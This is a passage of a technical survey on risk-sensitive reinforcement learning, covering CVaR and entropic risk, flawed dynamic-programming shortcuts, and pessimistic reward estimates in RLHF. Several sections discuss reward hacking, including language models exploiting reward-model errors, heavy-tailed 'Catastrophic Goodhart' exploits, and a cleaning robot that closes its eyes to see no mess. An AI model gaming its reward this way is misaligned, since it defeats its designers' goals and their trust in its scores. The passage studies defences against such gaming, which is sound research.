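With a discount factor γ they come apart. A gamble X that pays out t steps ahead contributes γ^t X to the return, and its entropic risk is

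−(1/β) log E[exp(−βγ^t X)] = γ^t × { −(1/(βγ^t)) log E[exp(−(βγ^t)X)] }.

The expression in braces is the entropic risk of X with βγ^t in place of β. Discounting therefore shrinks the stakes of a distant gamble, as it would for any agent, and also makes this agent less averse to the risk. With γ = 0.99, βγ^t falls to about 37% of β after 100 steps, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

This is enough to change decisions. An agent with β = 0.05 prefers Steady to Risky if the choice comes immediately, but 0.05 × 0.99^t falls below the switching point of about 0.044 at t = 13. The agent therefore plans to pick Steady if the choice comes before t = 13 and Risky if it comes later. If it resets t to 0 when a later choice arrives, it picks Steady instead, so it is again time-inconsistent. The designer can prevent this change of mind by including the time in the state, but then the agent grows less cautious as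 the episode goes on. Recursive entropic risk, the version that Bahrami and colleagues study, keeps the caution constant by applying the same β at every step.

### A shortcut that fails

Dynamic programming is the usual way to compute an ordinary agent's best policy. It finds the best action at the last step and works backwards. It can also find the policy with the best static CVaR if the state includes the running total, but the total can take any value, so many researchers considered this approach impractical. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* proposed tracking the adjusted risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. A single calculation was supposed to give the best policy for every starting α, provided it divided the levels finely enough.

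Many later methods built on this idea, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that it can return the wrong policy however finely one divides the risk levels. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy before the opponent changes the probabilities. In the shortcut, the agent chooses its action in each state after the opponent has set the risk level there. This gives the agent an advantage, so the calculation can produce a score that no real policy achieves.

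The shortcut scores a policy correctly if the policy's actions don't depend on the risk level, and Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed for so long. Methods that track the running total are unaffected, and a similar decomposition works for VaR. The tie-breaking method of Rigter and colleagues, however, starts from the flawed calculation, so it has no general guarantee of finding the best CVaR, though their point about ties is still correct.

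Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure in one of the counterexamples. An episode goes down one of two equally likely branches, and in the first the agent has three actions. For a starting α of 0.5, the shortcut returns a policy that takes action 2 at risk levels up to 0.5 and action 1 at higher levels. The agent reaches the first branch with a risk level of 0.5, so it takes action 2. But these episodes are exactly the worst half, so a correct evaluation needs a risk level of 1 in that branch, and at that level the policy would take action 1. The opponent in the calculation can't put full weight on the bad results of action 2 without making the agent switch to action 1, so the computed score is too high.

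They also showed that, in general, no single policy is optimal for all starting risk levels. In the same example, action 2 is best for a starting α below 0.375, action 3 is best up to about 0.69, and action 1 is best above that. Agents that start at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 can all reach the branch with a level of 0.5, so one policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting risk level.

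### Blindness to success

Larger problems usually require policy gradient methods, which run a batch of episodes and use the returns to adjust the policy slightly, making some actions more likely and others less likely. The standard version for CVaR uses only the worst fraction α of the batch, so with 400 episodes and α = 0.05, it learns from 20. It weights each one by R − q, where R is the episode's return and q is the estimated VaR, so the weights are zero at the edge of the tail and negative below it. This discourages actions from the worst episodes. Because the method discards the best episodes, it never directly encourages actions from them.

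Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting problem "blindness to success". It is worst when many bad episodes have exactly the same return, as often happens early in training. Suppose the worst quarter of episodes all return −32 and α is 0.05. Then q is also −32. Every episode in the tail has weight −32 − (−32) = 0, and the method ignores every episode above the tail, so the policy does not change and the next batch looks much the same.

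Random variation between batches could in principle break the deadlock, but Greenberg and colleagues proved that it rarely does. If the worst fraction b of returns are identical and b is larger than α, the probability of escaping within n updates, with N episodes in each batch, is at most

n × exp(−2N(b − α)²).

For b = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the chance of escaping in a million updates is less than one in ten million. A larger batch makes escape less likely because the estimate of the tail is more accurate.

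They demonstrated the problem in a maze with a short path and a long path to a goal worth 16 points. The agent loses a point for each step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path deducts an average of 32 points. The short path has the best mean return and the long path has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. During training with the standard method, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never used them and failed to learn the path. In most updates, the agent had wandered in all the worst episodes without meeting the guard or reaching the goal, and scored −32.

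Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Training begins with α = 1, so that the algorithm learns from every episode, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampler makes difficult conditions more common, for instance by posting the guard more often. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both parts were used. Without the gradual change in α, training still left out the successful episodes, and without the sampler, the agent learned the short path and kept to it. In a driving simulation at α = 0.01, the combination reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines, while the standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than an agent trained on the mean. The sampler requires some control over the training environment, which is easy in a simulation but often hard elsewhere.

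### Keeping the good episodes

Return capping, a method from Mead and colleagues, needs no such control. It trains on the capped returns of all episodes, so a successful episode scores higher than a failed one and the algorithm can learn from the difference.

The right cap is the VaR of a policy that the agent has not found yet. Mead and colleagues therefore start with a guess and move it a little towards the current policy's VaR after each update. They also set a minimum for the cap, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. Without this minimum, the cap for a policy that mostly fails would fall to the level of its failed returns. All its returns would then count the same, and the deadlock would recur.

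Each algorithm was run six times on a harder version of the maze, with no limit on the step penalties. Return capping learned the long path in every run, while the standard method never reached the goal. A stronger baseline, which applied the PPO algorithm only to the worst episodes, learned the long path in two runs and the short path in one, and failed to reach the goal in the other three. In a simpler maze with discrete squares, this baseline learned the long path consistently, but return capping needed about half as many steps to learn it.

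Another test was a betting game with 16 tokens, six rounds and an 80% chance of winning each bet. Betting everything each time gives the highest average return but leaves the agent with nothing in about 74% of games. At α = 0.2, the standard method learned to bet nothing, which is safe but far from the best CVaR, while return capping achieved a better CVaR.

In both mazes, setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value gave the worst results, because the agent settled on the short path before it had discovered the long one. With a low cap, the length of the route didn't affect the agent's objective as long as its return stayed above the cap, so it kept exploring. This indifference to returns above the cap helped the agent learn, though it can waste reward once the agent is trained.

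Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. They write the objective as

(1 − ω) CVaR_α + ω × (average VaR over levels from 0 to α),

where ω is between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal, so the objective is still CVaR, but the second term gives the algorithm another way to learn. VaR has a valid step-by-step decomposition, so that part of the training can use all the data, including the successes.

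Luo and Delage compared methods in three simulated tasks, with ten runs each and only 20 episodes per update. At α = 0.1, the standard CVaR method learns from only two of those episodes, and it failed in the maze. The new method found the maze's long path in every run, while return capping reached high returns but did not always find that path. In a lunar landing task at α = 0.2, landing on the right brought a random bonus that averaged zero, and only the new method learned to land on the left nearly every time. In a pole-balancing task, the new method reliably avoided a region with noisy rewards. Return capping earned high returns but did not reliably stay out of that region.

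The maze comparison may slightly understate how well return capping works, because Luo and Delage gave it the theoretically correct cap, the setting that had done worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes. They also haven't proved that the VaR part of their own method converges from an arbitrary starting point. All three remedies let the algorithm use successful episodes while keeping CVaR as the final objective.

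### Using the tail to find hard problems

Risk weighting can serve a different purpose in training language models. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, apply it to questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The common algorithm GRPO generates several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. Ren and colleagues argue that training on the mean therefore concentrates on questions the model can already answer fairly often. The model also becomes overconfident, producing a narrower range of answers and exploring less.

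With only two possible rewards, the tail of a single question's distribution carries little information. RiskPO therefore groups questions into bundles and adds up their scores, so a bundle of five can score from 0 to 5. It then divides the bundles into three bands by score, giving the lowest band extra weight and the middle band normal weight, and ignoring the top band. As in the standard CVaR method, no bundle has a positive coefficient in the update. The algorithm pushes the model away from the answers in low-scoring bundles, and pushes harder the lower the score.

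Ren and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that their risk-averse update slows the loss of variety in the answers. They also report better results than GRPO in mathematics, code generation and reasoning about images, including on tests that allow many attempts at each question. They take this as a sign that the trained model has learned to solve new problems rather than to repeat known solutions more reliably.

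If every answer to a question is wrong, however, the scores of its bundles differ only because of the other questions. The scores therefore can't show which wrong answer came closest, and can only push the model to try a different one.

Here, risk weighting directs more of the training towards low-scoring problems, which the model has yet to solve. It does not make the finished model cautious. If the checker wrongly rejects correct answers to a question, RiskPO treats that question as hard and pushes the model away from those answers more strongly.

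## The case that risk aversion guards against a wrong reward

The opponent in the earlier sections changed the probabilities of outcomes, but in the first of the three views it changes their rewards. Nobody knows exactly what an answer or action is worth, so under this approach, called pessimism, the designer scores an option below its average estimate when that estimate is uncertain.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

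Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question and a reward model scores them. Ninety are ordinary answers with a true reward of 50, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2. The other ten are strange answers with a true reward of 30. The reward model's training data contained few answers like them, so the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 30. The errors are independent and average zero for both kinds of answer.

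The top score among the ordinary answers is about 55. Among the strange answers it averages about 76, because one of ten large errors is likely to be large and positive. Picking the highest score therefore selects a strange answer about nine times in ten, and the average true reward is about 32. Subtracting 0.05 times the variance of the error from each score lowers ordinary answers by 0.2 and strange ones by 45. A strange answer is then picked only about one time in ten, and the average true reward rises to about 48. Economists call the problem with picking the highest score the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

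A general argument also supports caution. Suppose every score has a margin of error that really does contain the true reward, and a cautious agent picks the answer whose range has the highest lower end. The true reward of that answer is at least the lower end of its range, which is at least as high as the lower end of the best answer's range. That in turn is at most two margins below the best answer's true reward. The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin on the best answer, however wrong the other scores are. An agent that picks the highest score can lose up to the margin on the best answer plus the margin on the answer it picks, and the second margin may be enormous if that answer is an exploit.

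Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, prove a result of this kind for best-of-N sampling, where a language model generates N answers and a reward model picks one. The expected loss of the cautious rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of human comparisons available to learn from. The comparisons need to cover the best answers well, but not every possible answer. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which allows Liu and colleagues to calculate the margins.

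### The effective reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for how much to mark down an uncertain reward. They replace the reward model's single score for an answer with a distribution p over possible rewards. An opponent then picks another distribution Q to make the expected reward low, and pays for moving away from p:

effective reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + (1/β) KL(Q‖p) }.

This is the entropic opponent from earlier, with the reward r of one answer in place of the return of an episode. The solution is also the same. The opponent makes Q proportional to p times exp(−βr), and substituting this gives

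effective reward = −(1/β) log E_p[exp(−βr)],

the entropic risk of the reward. (Hahami and colleagues write 1/β for the β used here.) If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−βr) is exp(−βμ + β²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β leaves

effective reward = μ − (β/2)σ².

The deduction in the example with 100 answers was this formula with β = 0.1.

The effective reward is a single number for each answer, so developers can use it in place of the usual score and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged. RLHF normally maximises the average score minus a penalty on the KL divergence between the model in training and a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. Hahami and colleagues suggest that developers who already divide the KL divergence by some β use the same β in the effective reward, which leaves nothing new to tune. The researchers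 acknowledge that this is a convenience, because the coefficient in the penalty limits how far the model drifts, while the one in the effective reward reflects how wrong the reward might be.

### Ten reward models, two of them suspicious

The distribution p often comes from a reward model ensemble, a set of reward models whose disagreement represents uncertainty. With K models, exp(−βr) is averaged over their K scores. Coste and colleagues tried three simpler ways of combining the scores in 2024, and Hahami and colleagues later showed that each is a limit or an approximation of the effective reward.

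- **The average of the scores** is the limit as β approaches 0, when any change to p is too expensive for the opponent.
- **The lowest score** is the limit as β approaches infinity. The effective reward is never below the lowest score and never more than log(K)/β above it, and this gap shrinks to zero.
- **The average minus λ times the variance** is exact for a normal distribution if λ = β/2. For other distributions it keeps the first two terms of the series for entropic risk and drops the rest.

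Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models scoring a suspect answer. Eight give it a high score and two flag it. Suppose the eight give it 100 and the other two give it 0, while all ten give a plainer answer 50. The suspect answer averages 80, so ordinary training favours it.

| β | Weight on the two dissenters | Effective reward | Average minus (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
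| 0.01 | 40% | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| 0.02 | 65% | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 31.7 | 35.6 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 16.1 | −8.9 |

The plainer answer ranks higher once β is above about 0.028. At β = 0.1, the variance formula gives −8.9, although no model scored the answer below 0, so no reweighting of the ten scores could produce a negative average. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles. A few scores provide little information about the shape of a distribution, and one stray low score can dominate the exact formula. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five.

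If only one model in ten had flagged the answer, its scores across the models would match Risky's returns across episodes. Its effective reward at β = 0.05 would be 44.9, still lower than the plainer answer's. If no model had flagged it, its effective reward would be 100 at every β. The method therefore works only if at least one model flags the answer. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that pessimistic ensembles reduce exploitation, but also that their members can share errors.

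### The optimistic mirror image

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't make an agent cautious by itself. Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward from a standard Bayesian account of RLHF, and it goes the other way. In this account, an answer with reward r is "optimal" with probability exp(βr), after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. Training moves the reference model towards answers that are likely to be optimal. If the reward is uncertain, the probability that an answer is optimal is the average of exp(βr), which corresponds to

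optimistic effective reward = (1/β) log E_p[exp(βr)].

This is never below the average, and for a normal distribution it is μ + (β/2)σ². At β = 0.05, the suspect answer scores 95.6, compared with 31.7 under the pessimistic formula. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) had similarly observed, in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, that when returns are uncertain, directly maximising the probability of optimality produces risk-seeking behaviour, because variance raises the score.

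An ordinary reward model outputs one score, so training on it doesn't account for uncertainty. If that score is the average estimate and the distribution is symmetric, it lies halfway between the values the two formulas give. Such training doesn't favour answers because they are uncertain, but it doesn't offset the winner's curse either.

### Inverse reward design

Pessimism about rewards predates these ensembles. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested combining several reward functions by taking their average, minimum or a quantile, but warned that some bad behaviour might score well on all of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) then proposed a way to work out where a reward function can be trusted.

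An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward and checks that it works on maps of dirt and grass. The robot is later used on ground that also contains lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that optimised the reward as written would drive straight into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

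P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(k × true return from using the proxy in training).

A larger k means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this model of the designer into a distribution over true rewards given the proxy. Alice's maps had no lava, so a true reward that heavily penalises lava explains her choice of proxy as well as one that ignores lava. The robot therefore becomes fairly sure of the reward for grass but stays very unsure of the reward for lava.

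However, a robot that maximised its average return over this distribution would act exactly as if the average reward function were certain to be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample reward functions from the distribution and choose the route with the best worst case. They tried taking the worst case once for the whole route and separately at each step. The per-step version is more pessimistic, since a different reward function can apply at every step, but it was much more robust in their tests. To avoid lava, it needs only one sampled function that gives lava a low reward, whereas the whole-route version needs a single function that gives a low reward to every doubtful type of ground.

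Worst cases also depend on where the zero of each reward function is set. Suppose A gives 4 for turning left and 2 for right, while B gives 1 for left and 2 for right. The worst case is 1 for left and 2 for right, so the robot turns right. Adding 10 to both of B's rewards doesn't change which turn scores higher under B, but the worst cases become 4 and 2, and the robot turns left. The designer therefore has to choose a common reference point. One option is to give the starting state the same value under every function, so that a very uncertain robot stays where it is. Measuring rewards against typical behaviour in training worked best in the tests. Reward model ensembles have the same problem. A model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers, so each member can have a different zero. These different zeros don't affect which answer has the best average score, but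 they can affect the minimum and the variance.

The experiments used small grid maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing. In one version, the readings from two sensors matched for every type of ground in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The literal robot tended to go to the lava, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors matched. The method also reduced contact with lava when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers per square. It did less well when Alice had built her reward on a classifier that sorted all ground into the three types she knew.

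*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method requires the robot to know which proxies the designer could have chosen and how an agent would behave under each. The true reward, or something close to it, must also be among the candidate rewards. Even then, the robot avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and think the robot should ask the designer about such cases.

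### Disagreement among raters

People may also disagree about what a good answer is. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict the spread of ratings by estimating 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The reward for training a language model is the average of −exp(−βr) over the 19 estimates r. Every quantile affects this average, but the lowest affect it most. Individual answers are ranked in the same order as under the entropic effective reward.

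Dorka compared a language model trained this way with one trained on the average of the same distribution. The risk-averse model's answers had higher estimated reward quantiles from 5% to 25% and a similar average reward, which suggests that risk aversion can leave average reward largely unchanged. However, Dorka scored the language models with the same reward model used to train them, so the result doesn't show that either improved by the true reward.

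The spread here represents disagreement among raters that would remain however much data Dorka collected, not the reward model's uncertainty from limited training data. An answer that divides raters gets a lower score, but a new kind of exploit may not, because a reward model can predict a narrow spread of high ratings for an answer unlike any it was trained on.

### Protection from acting randomly

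Some protection against a wrong reward comes from a common training method that involves no explicit uncertainty. Entropy-regularised algorithms add a bonus for unpredictable actions, equal to the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Eysenbach and Levine proved that the reward plus this bonus equals the worst expected reward over a class of altered rewards:

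r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − log q(a|s), where q can be any policy.

In their example, one action gives a reward of 2 and another gives a reward of 1. The best policy with the entropy bonus takes the first action 73% of the time. Against this policy, the opponent's best choice gives both actions a reward of 2.31, so the agent can't gain by changing its policy. If the agent always took the first action, the opponent could leave that action's reward at 2 and raise the other action's reward without limit.

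This protects against having neglected a good action. When the number of actions is finite, −log q is never negative, so no altered reward is lower than the original. The class therefore excludes an exploit with a proxy reward of 1,000 and a true reward of 0. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe a more general form of the class, which includes somewhat lower rewards, but the opponent still can't reduce any reward by much. They also found that the protection is significant only when the entropy bonus has a fairly large weight.

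### No credit for implausible scores

The KL penalty in RLHF works much like the entropy bonus, and it has a weakness that a cap on the reward can fix. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into the true reward and an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference model and earning no more true reward than it does.

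Suppose one in a million of the reference model's answers is an exploit that scores a million. Raising the exploit's frequency to one in 10,000 adds about 99 to the average score but less than 0.0005 to the KL divergence. If no answer can score more than 100, the same change adds at most 0.01 to the average.

CVaR's hard cap and entropic risk's soft cap both limit rare, huge returns. Good behaviour rarely earns such returns, so limiting them sacrifices little true reward and removes much of the incentive for extreme exploits. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward function prevents the failure they describe. Bounding only the average reward doesn't work. Once the average is close to its limit, the model can improve its objective only by moving back towards the reference model, and a few huge scores are enough to keep the average up while it does so.

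A cap does not help against exploits that earn ordinary rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes, which earns it the same reward as cleaning the room. The paper adds that a designer may have to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step, since an agent could otherwise collect small capped rewards repeatedly.

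CVaR's cap moves, so only a cap fixed in advance limits an exploit that works every time. If honest work earns 50 and the fixed cap is 60, the exploit still earns more. With the cap at 50 the two tie, and a KL penalty can then make the agent favour honest work, provided the reference model rarely uses the exploit. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how much honest work can earn. A cap below that level removes the incentive to do better work.

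### When the effective reward can be trusted

Hahami and colleagues give a derivation but no experiments, and they state conditions for using it. First, the uncertainty has to be calibrated, meaning that the estimated spread of rewards should match how wrong the reward model is. If the reward model in the first example had estimated its errors on strange answers at 2 instead of 30, each strange answer would have lost 0.2 points instead of 45, and one would again have won about nine times in ten.

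Ordinary reward models are poorly suited to this because each training example usually records only which of two answers the rater preferred. A preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99%. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the confidence in the label and training with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a predicted probability and the target. AI raters make this easier because developers can ask them to state their confidence in every judgement.

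The other condition concerns very low rewards. If their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the reward decreases, the average of exp(−βr) is infinite and the effective reward is minus infinity. Two answers with such tails get the same score even if one is clearly better. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for these cases, since it stays finite as long as the average reward does.

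## The case that a risk-adjusted score is one more proxy

CVaR can replace the entropic formula, but it too must be calculated from a distribution. Nobody knows the true distribution of returns, so designers estimate CVaR from a model or a sample of episodes, and the agent maximises the estimate. A policy can score well because it is safe or because the model or sample misses its dangers, and the optimiser does not distinguish between the two. Sceptics therefore argue that the risk-adjusted score is a proxy for safety, and that Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to the proxy reward. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where regulators have used risk measures since the 1990s to decide how much capital banks must hold.

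### How a bank can game value-at-risk

The regulators' standard measure was VaR at α = 0.01. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Danielsson (2000) argued that such figures become unreliable once banks act on them, and proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose."

Part of the argument is that forecasting risk in a market changes how people trade, and their trading changes the risk. Before the Russian financial crisis of 1998, many institutions had fitted similar models to data from several calm years. When the crisis came, volatility more than doubled for some assets, and many institutions breached their risk limits at once. They all sold volatile assets, which drove prices down further and left few buyers. Danielsson notes that the crash of 1987 followed a similar course because many investors were using the same hedging strategy, although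 regulation played no direct role.

A single bank can also defeat VaR, because VaR is only one point on the distribution of returns. Suppose a bank's portfolio returns 1 in 98% of periods and −10 in the other 2%. The bank signs a contract that pays it 11 in three-quarters of the bad periods and costs it another 50 in the remaining quarter.

| | Before the contract | After the contract |
|---|---|---|
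| Mean | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| VaR, α = 0.01 | −10 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | −10 | −29.5 |
| Worst return | −10 | −60 |

Heavy losses now occur in 0.5% of periods, which is too rare to affect VaR at α = 0.01. The bank reports a much better VaR, although it earns less on average and its worst loss is six times as large. Danielsson describes how a bank could get this kind of result by buying one option and selling another.

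### Why a limit on VaR can deepen the worst losses

This can happen even when an investor isn't trying to mislead anyone. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out what an investor does under a VaR limit, when they maximise expected utility but must keep final wealth above a floor with probability at least 1 − α.

In a small example, a market can end in one of three states, and an investor with 100 to spend can buy claims that each pay 1 in a particular state. Claims on the worst state are expensive relative to its probability, because most people are short of money in that state. The investor has logarithmic utility, so they divide the 100 among the claims in proportion to the states' probabilities.

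| State | Probability | Price of a claim | Wealth without a limit | Wealth with a VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.75 | 120 | 114.9 |
| Bad | 5% | 0.10 | 50 | 90 |
| Worst | 5% | 0.15 | 33.3 | 31.9 |

The limit in the last column requires wealth of at least 90 with probability 95%, so the investor may let wealth fall below 90 in one of the two poor states. Guaranteeing 90 costs 9 in the bad state and 13.5 in the worst, so the investor protects the bad state. This costs 4 more than the investor was already spending there, and the extra money is taken from the other two states. As a result, the chance of ending below 90 halves, but the worst outcome gets worse.

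Basak and Shapiro prove that the same thing happens with a continuous range of states. The investor protects the middling states and leaves the worst ones, with a total probability of exactly α, unprotected. In their numerical cases, losses in those worst states were 1% to 10% larger than those of an investor with no limit. The investor may also hold more stocks than one with no limit when the market could still end on either side of the boundary, because a large bet on stocks might bring wealth back to the floor. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the problem is milder if prices can jump, since the investor then comes closer to protecting every state.

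CVaR, often called expected shortfall in finance, was meant to remove this fault, since it falls when the losses beyond the VaR grow. It falls from −10 to −29.5 in the bank's case and, at α = 0.05, from 33.3 to 31.9 in the investor's. Danielsson points out that a bank can't use the option strategy to improve its expected shortfall. Basak and Shapiro propose a similar remedy, a limit on the expected shortfall below the floor, weighted by the price of wealth in each state. Under this limit, the investor buys some protection even in the worst states and loses less there than an unregulated investor would. In many of their cases, losses in those states were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under this one.

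These results assume that the investor knows the probability of every state. If the investor has to estimate CVaR, the estimate can miss a loss entirely.

### A hundred clean runs

Suppose a policy returns 1 in 99.5% of episodes and −1,000 in the other 0.5%. Its mean is about −4 and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is about −99. A safe alternative returns 0.5 every time. The designers test each policy in 100 episodes.

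The chance that the loss never appears in those episodes is 0.995^100, or about 61%. In that case every return is 1, so the estimated mean, VaR, CVaR and entropic risk are all 1, for any α or β. The dangerous policy then scores higher than the safe one on all four, although its true entropic risk at β = 0.05 is about −894. If the loss appears once, the estimated CVaR is about −199, and further losses lower it more, so the CVaR estimate is either far too high or far too low.

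Comparing many policies, as an optimiser does, makes the problem worse. Given ten policies like the dangerous one, each tested separately, the chance that at least one has a clean record is over 99.9%. Suppose there are also 1,000 policies that return 2 in ordinary episodes but lose 1,000 in 5% of them. Each has a 0.6% chance of a clean record, so about six will have one. The optimiser picks one of these because its estimated CVaR is 2. The wider search has overoptimised a proxy, the estimated CVaR, raising it from 1 to 2 while lowering the true mean from about −4 to about −48.

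### Portfolios that seem to have no risk

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that the estimate can fail completely, and that the properties that make a measure coherent cause the failure. Suppose asset A happened to beat asset B by at least 1 in every month of the sample. An investor who buys one more unit of A and sells one more unit of B, borrowing it if necessary, improves the result of every observed month by at least 1, so the estimated CVaR also rises by at least 1. The investor can repeat this without limit, so the score has no maximum. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits call the result "the illusion of a portfolio without risk", because B may beat A in the next sample.

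Combinations of assets can also dominate in this way, and they are easier to find when there are more assets. For the most cautious version of CVaR, which counts only the single worst observation, Kondor and Varga-Haszonits give an exact formula for the probability that a best portfolio exists. The formula assumes that returns come from a family of distributions that includes the normal. With 20 observations, no best portfolio exists in about 0.2% of samples if there are five assets and in about 32% if there are ten. In very large samples, there is almost never a best portfolio once the number of assets exceeds half the number of observations. The threshold is nearly the same for CVaR at the levels used in practice. Variance is less fragile, because a best portfolio exists as long as there are more observations than assets.

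Runaway positions require unlimited borrowing, which has no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning. But Kondor and Varga-Haszonits point out that a ban on borrowing doesn't remove the instability. The investor puts as much as the rules allow into whichever asset did best in the sample, and moves it all when a different asset does best in a new sample. A flexible policy trained on a handful of bad episodes could plausibly fail in this milder way.

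### How much error optimisation adds

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, measured the gap between estimated and true risk. They simulated the returns of five assets, with averages and correlations taken from five American stock indices. An investor saw the returns for a limited number of months and chose the portfolio with the best estimated CVaR for the worst 1% of months. Because the returns were simulated, Lim and colleagues could calculate the portfolio's true CVaR. They repeated this 50 times for each setting and, for comparison, chose portfolios by minimising the estimated variance.

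The table gives CVaR as a loss, so smaller is better. The unit is a hundredth of a percent of the investment per month. The investor knew the true average returns and aimed for 40 units a month.

| Market | Data | Estimated CVaR | True CVaR | True CVaR if minimising variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal returns | 50 months | 171–588 | 621–942 | 613–691 |
| Normal returns | 400 months | 484–692 | 612–709 | 612–620 |
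| Occasional crashes | 50 months | 1,053–4,957 | 2,736–10,610 | 2,721–2,992 |
| Occasional crashes | 400 months | 1,904–3,940 | 2,728–3,388 | 2,720–2,745 |

In 50 simulations with normal returns and 50 months of data, the highest CVaR estimate was below the lowest true value. The worst 1% of 50 months is less than one month, so the estimate depended entirely on the worst month. Investors who minimised variance, which uses every month, ended up with a better CVaR than those who minimised CVaR directly.

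Lim and colleagues also compared the optimised portfolios with randomly drawn ones. Estimated losses were slightly too low on average for the random portfolios, and usually much further below their true values for the optimised ones. So much of the error came from choosing the portfolio with the best estimate, which is the winner's curse again.

More data narrows the gap, and CVaR sometimes does better than variance. In a market with an even heavier tail of losses, minimising CVaR gave investors with 400 months of data and no target return a true CVaR between 988 and 1,177, while minimising variance gave them one between 980 and 1,580. But 400 months is over 33 years, and Lim and colleagues note that investors rarely use data more than five years old because markets change.

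### The least reliable part of the model

Any measure that depends on rare events is hard to estimate from limited data. Banks had to report VaR for ten-day periods, and regulators sometimes recommended using 250 days of data. That gives only 25 separate ten-day returns from which to estimate a loss that should occur once in 100 periods. Danielsson puts the minimum at 3,000 days. Common models were inaccurate even for daily returns. With one model, losses exceeded VaR between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as expected, depending on the asset and the length of the data.

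A model can fill in missing data only by assuming that rare events resemble common ones. Danielsson cites evidence that this assumption is wrong for stock markets. The correlation between American and German shares was about 9% in months when both markets rose and 52% in months when both fell. A model fitted mainly to ordinary months would overestimate how much protection an investor gets from holding both.

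An agent that trains for millions of episodes in a simulator will eventually see a loss that occurs once in 200, but only if someone has built that loss into the simulator. The opponent behind CVaR can't add a missing loss, because it can't raise a probability of zero. An agent that learns its own model has the same problem. Its plans may take it into states where it has little experience, and if the model contains no disaster there, the plan looks safe.

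### Making rare events common

One remedy is to produce the rare events more often on purpose. Greenberg and colleagues do this with the sampler that posts the maze's guard more often. They prove that drawing episodes directly from the worst fraction α would cut the variance of the training updates to at most α times its usual value. A designer can do the same in testing. Suppose the −1,000 loss occurs whenever a sensor fails, and sensors fail in one episode out of 200. If the designer makes the sensor fail in one test episode out of ten, the chance that 100 tests miss the loss drops from 61% to less than 0.01%. Under this method, called importance sampling, each failed episode must count for a twentieth of its normal weight to keep the estimate correct, since failures are 20 times as common as in reality.

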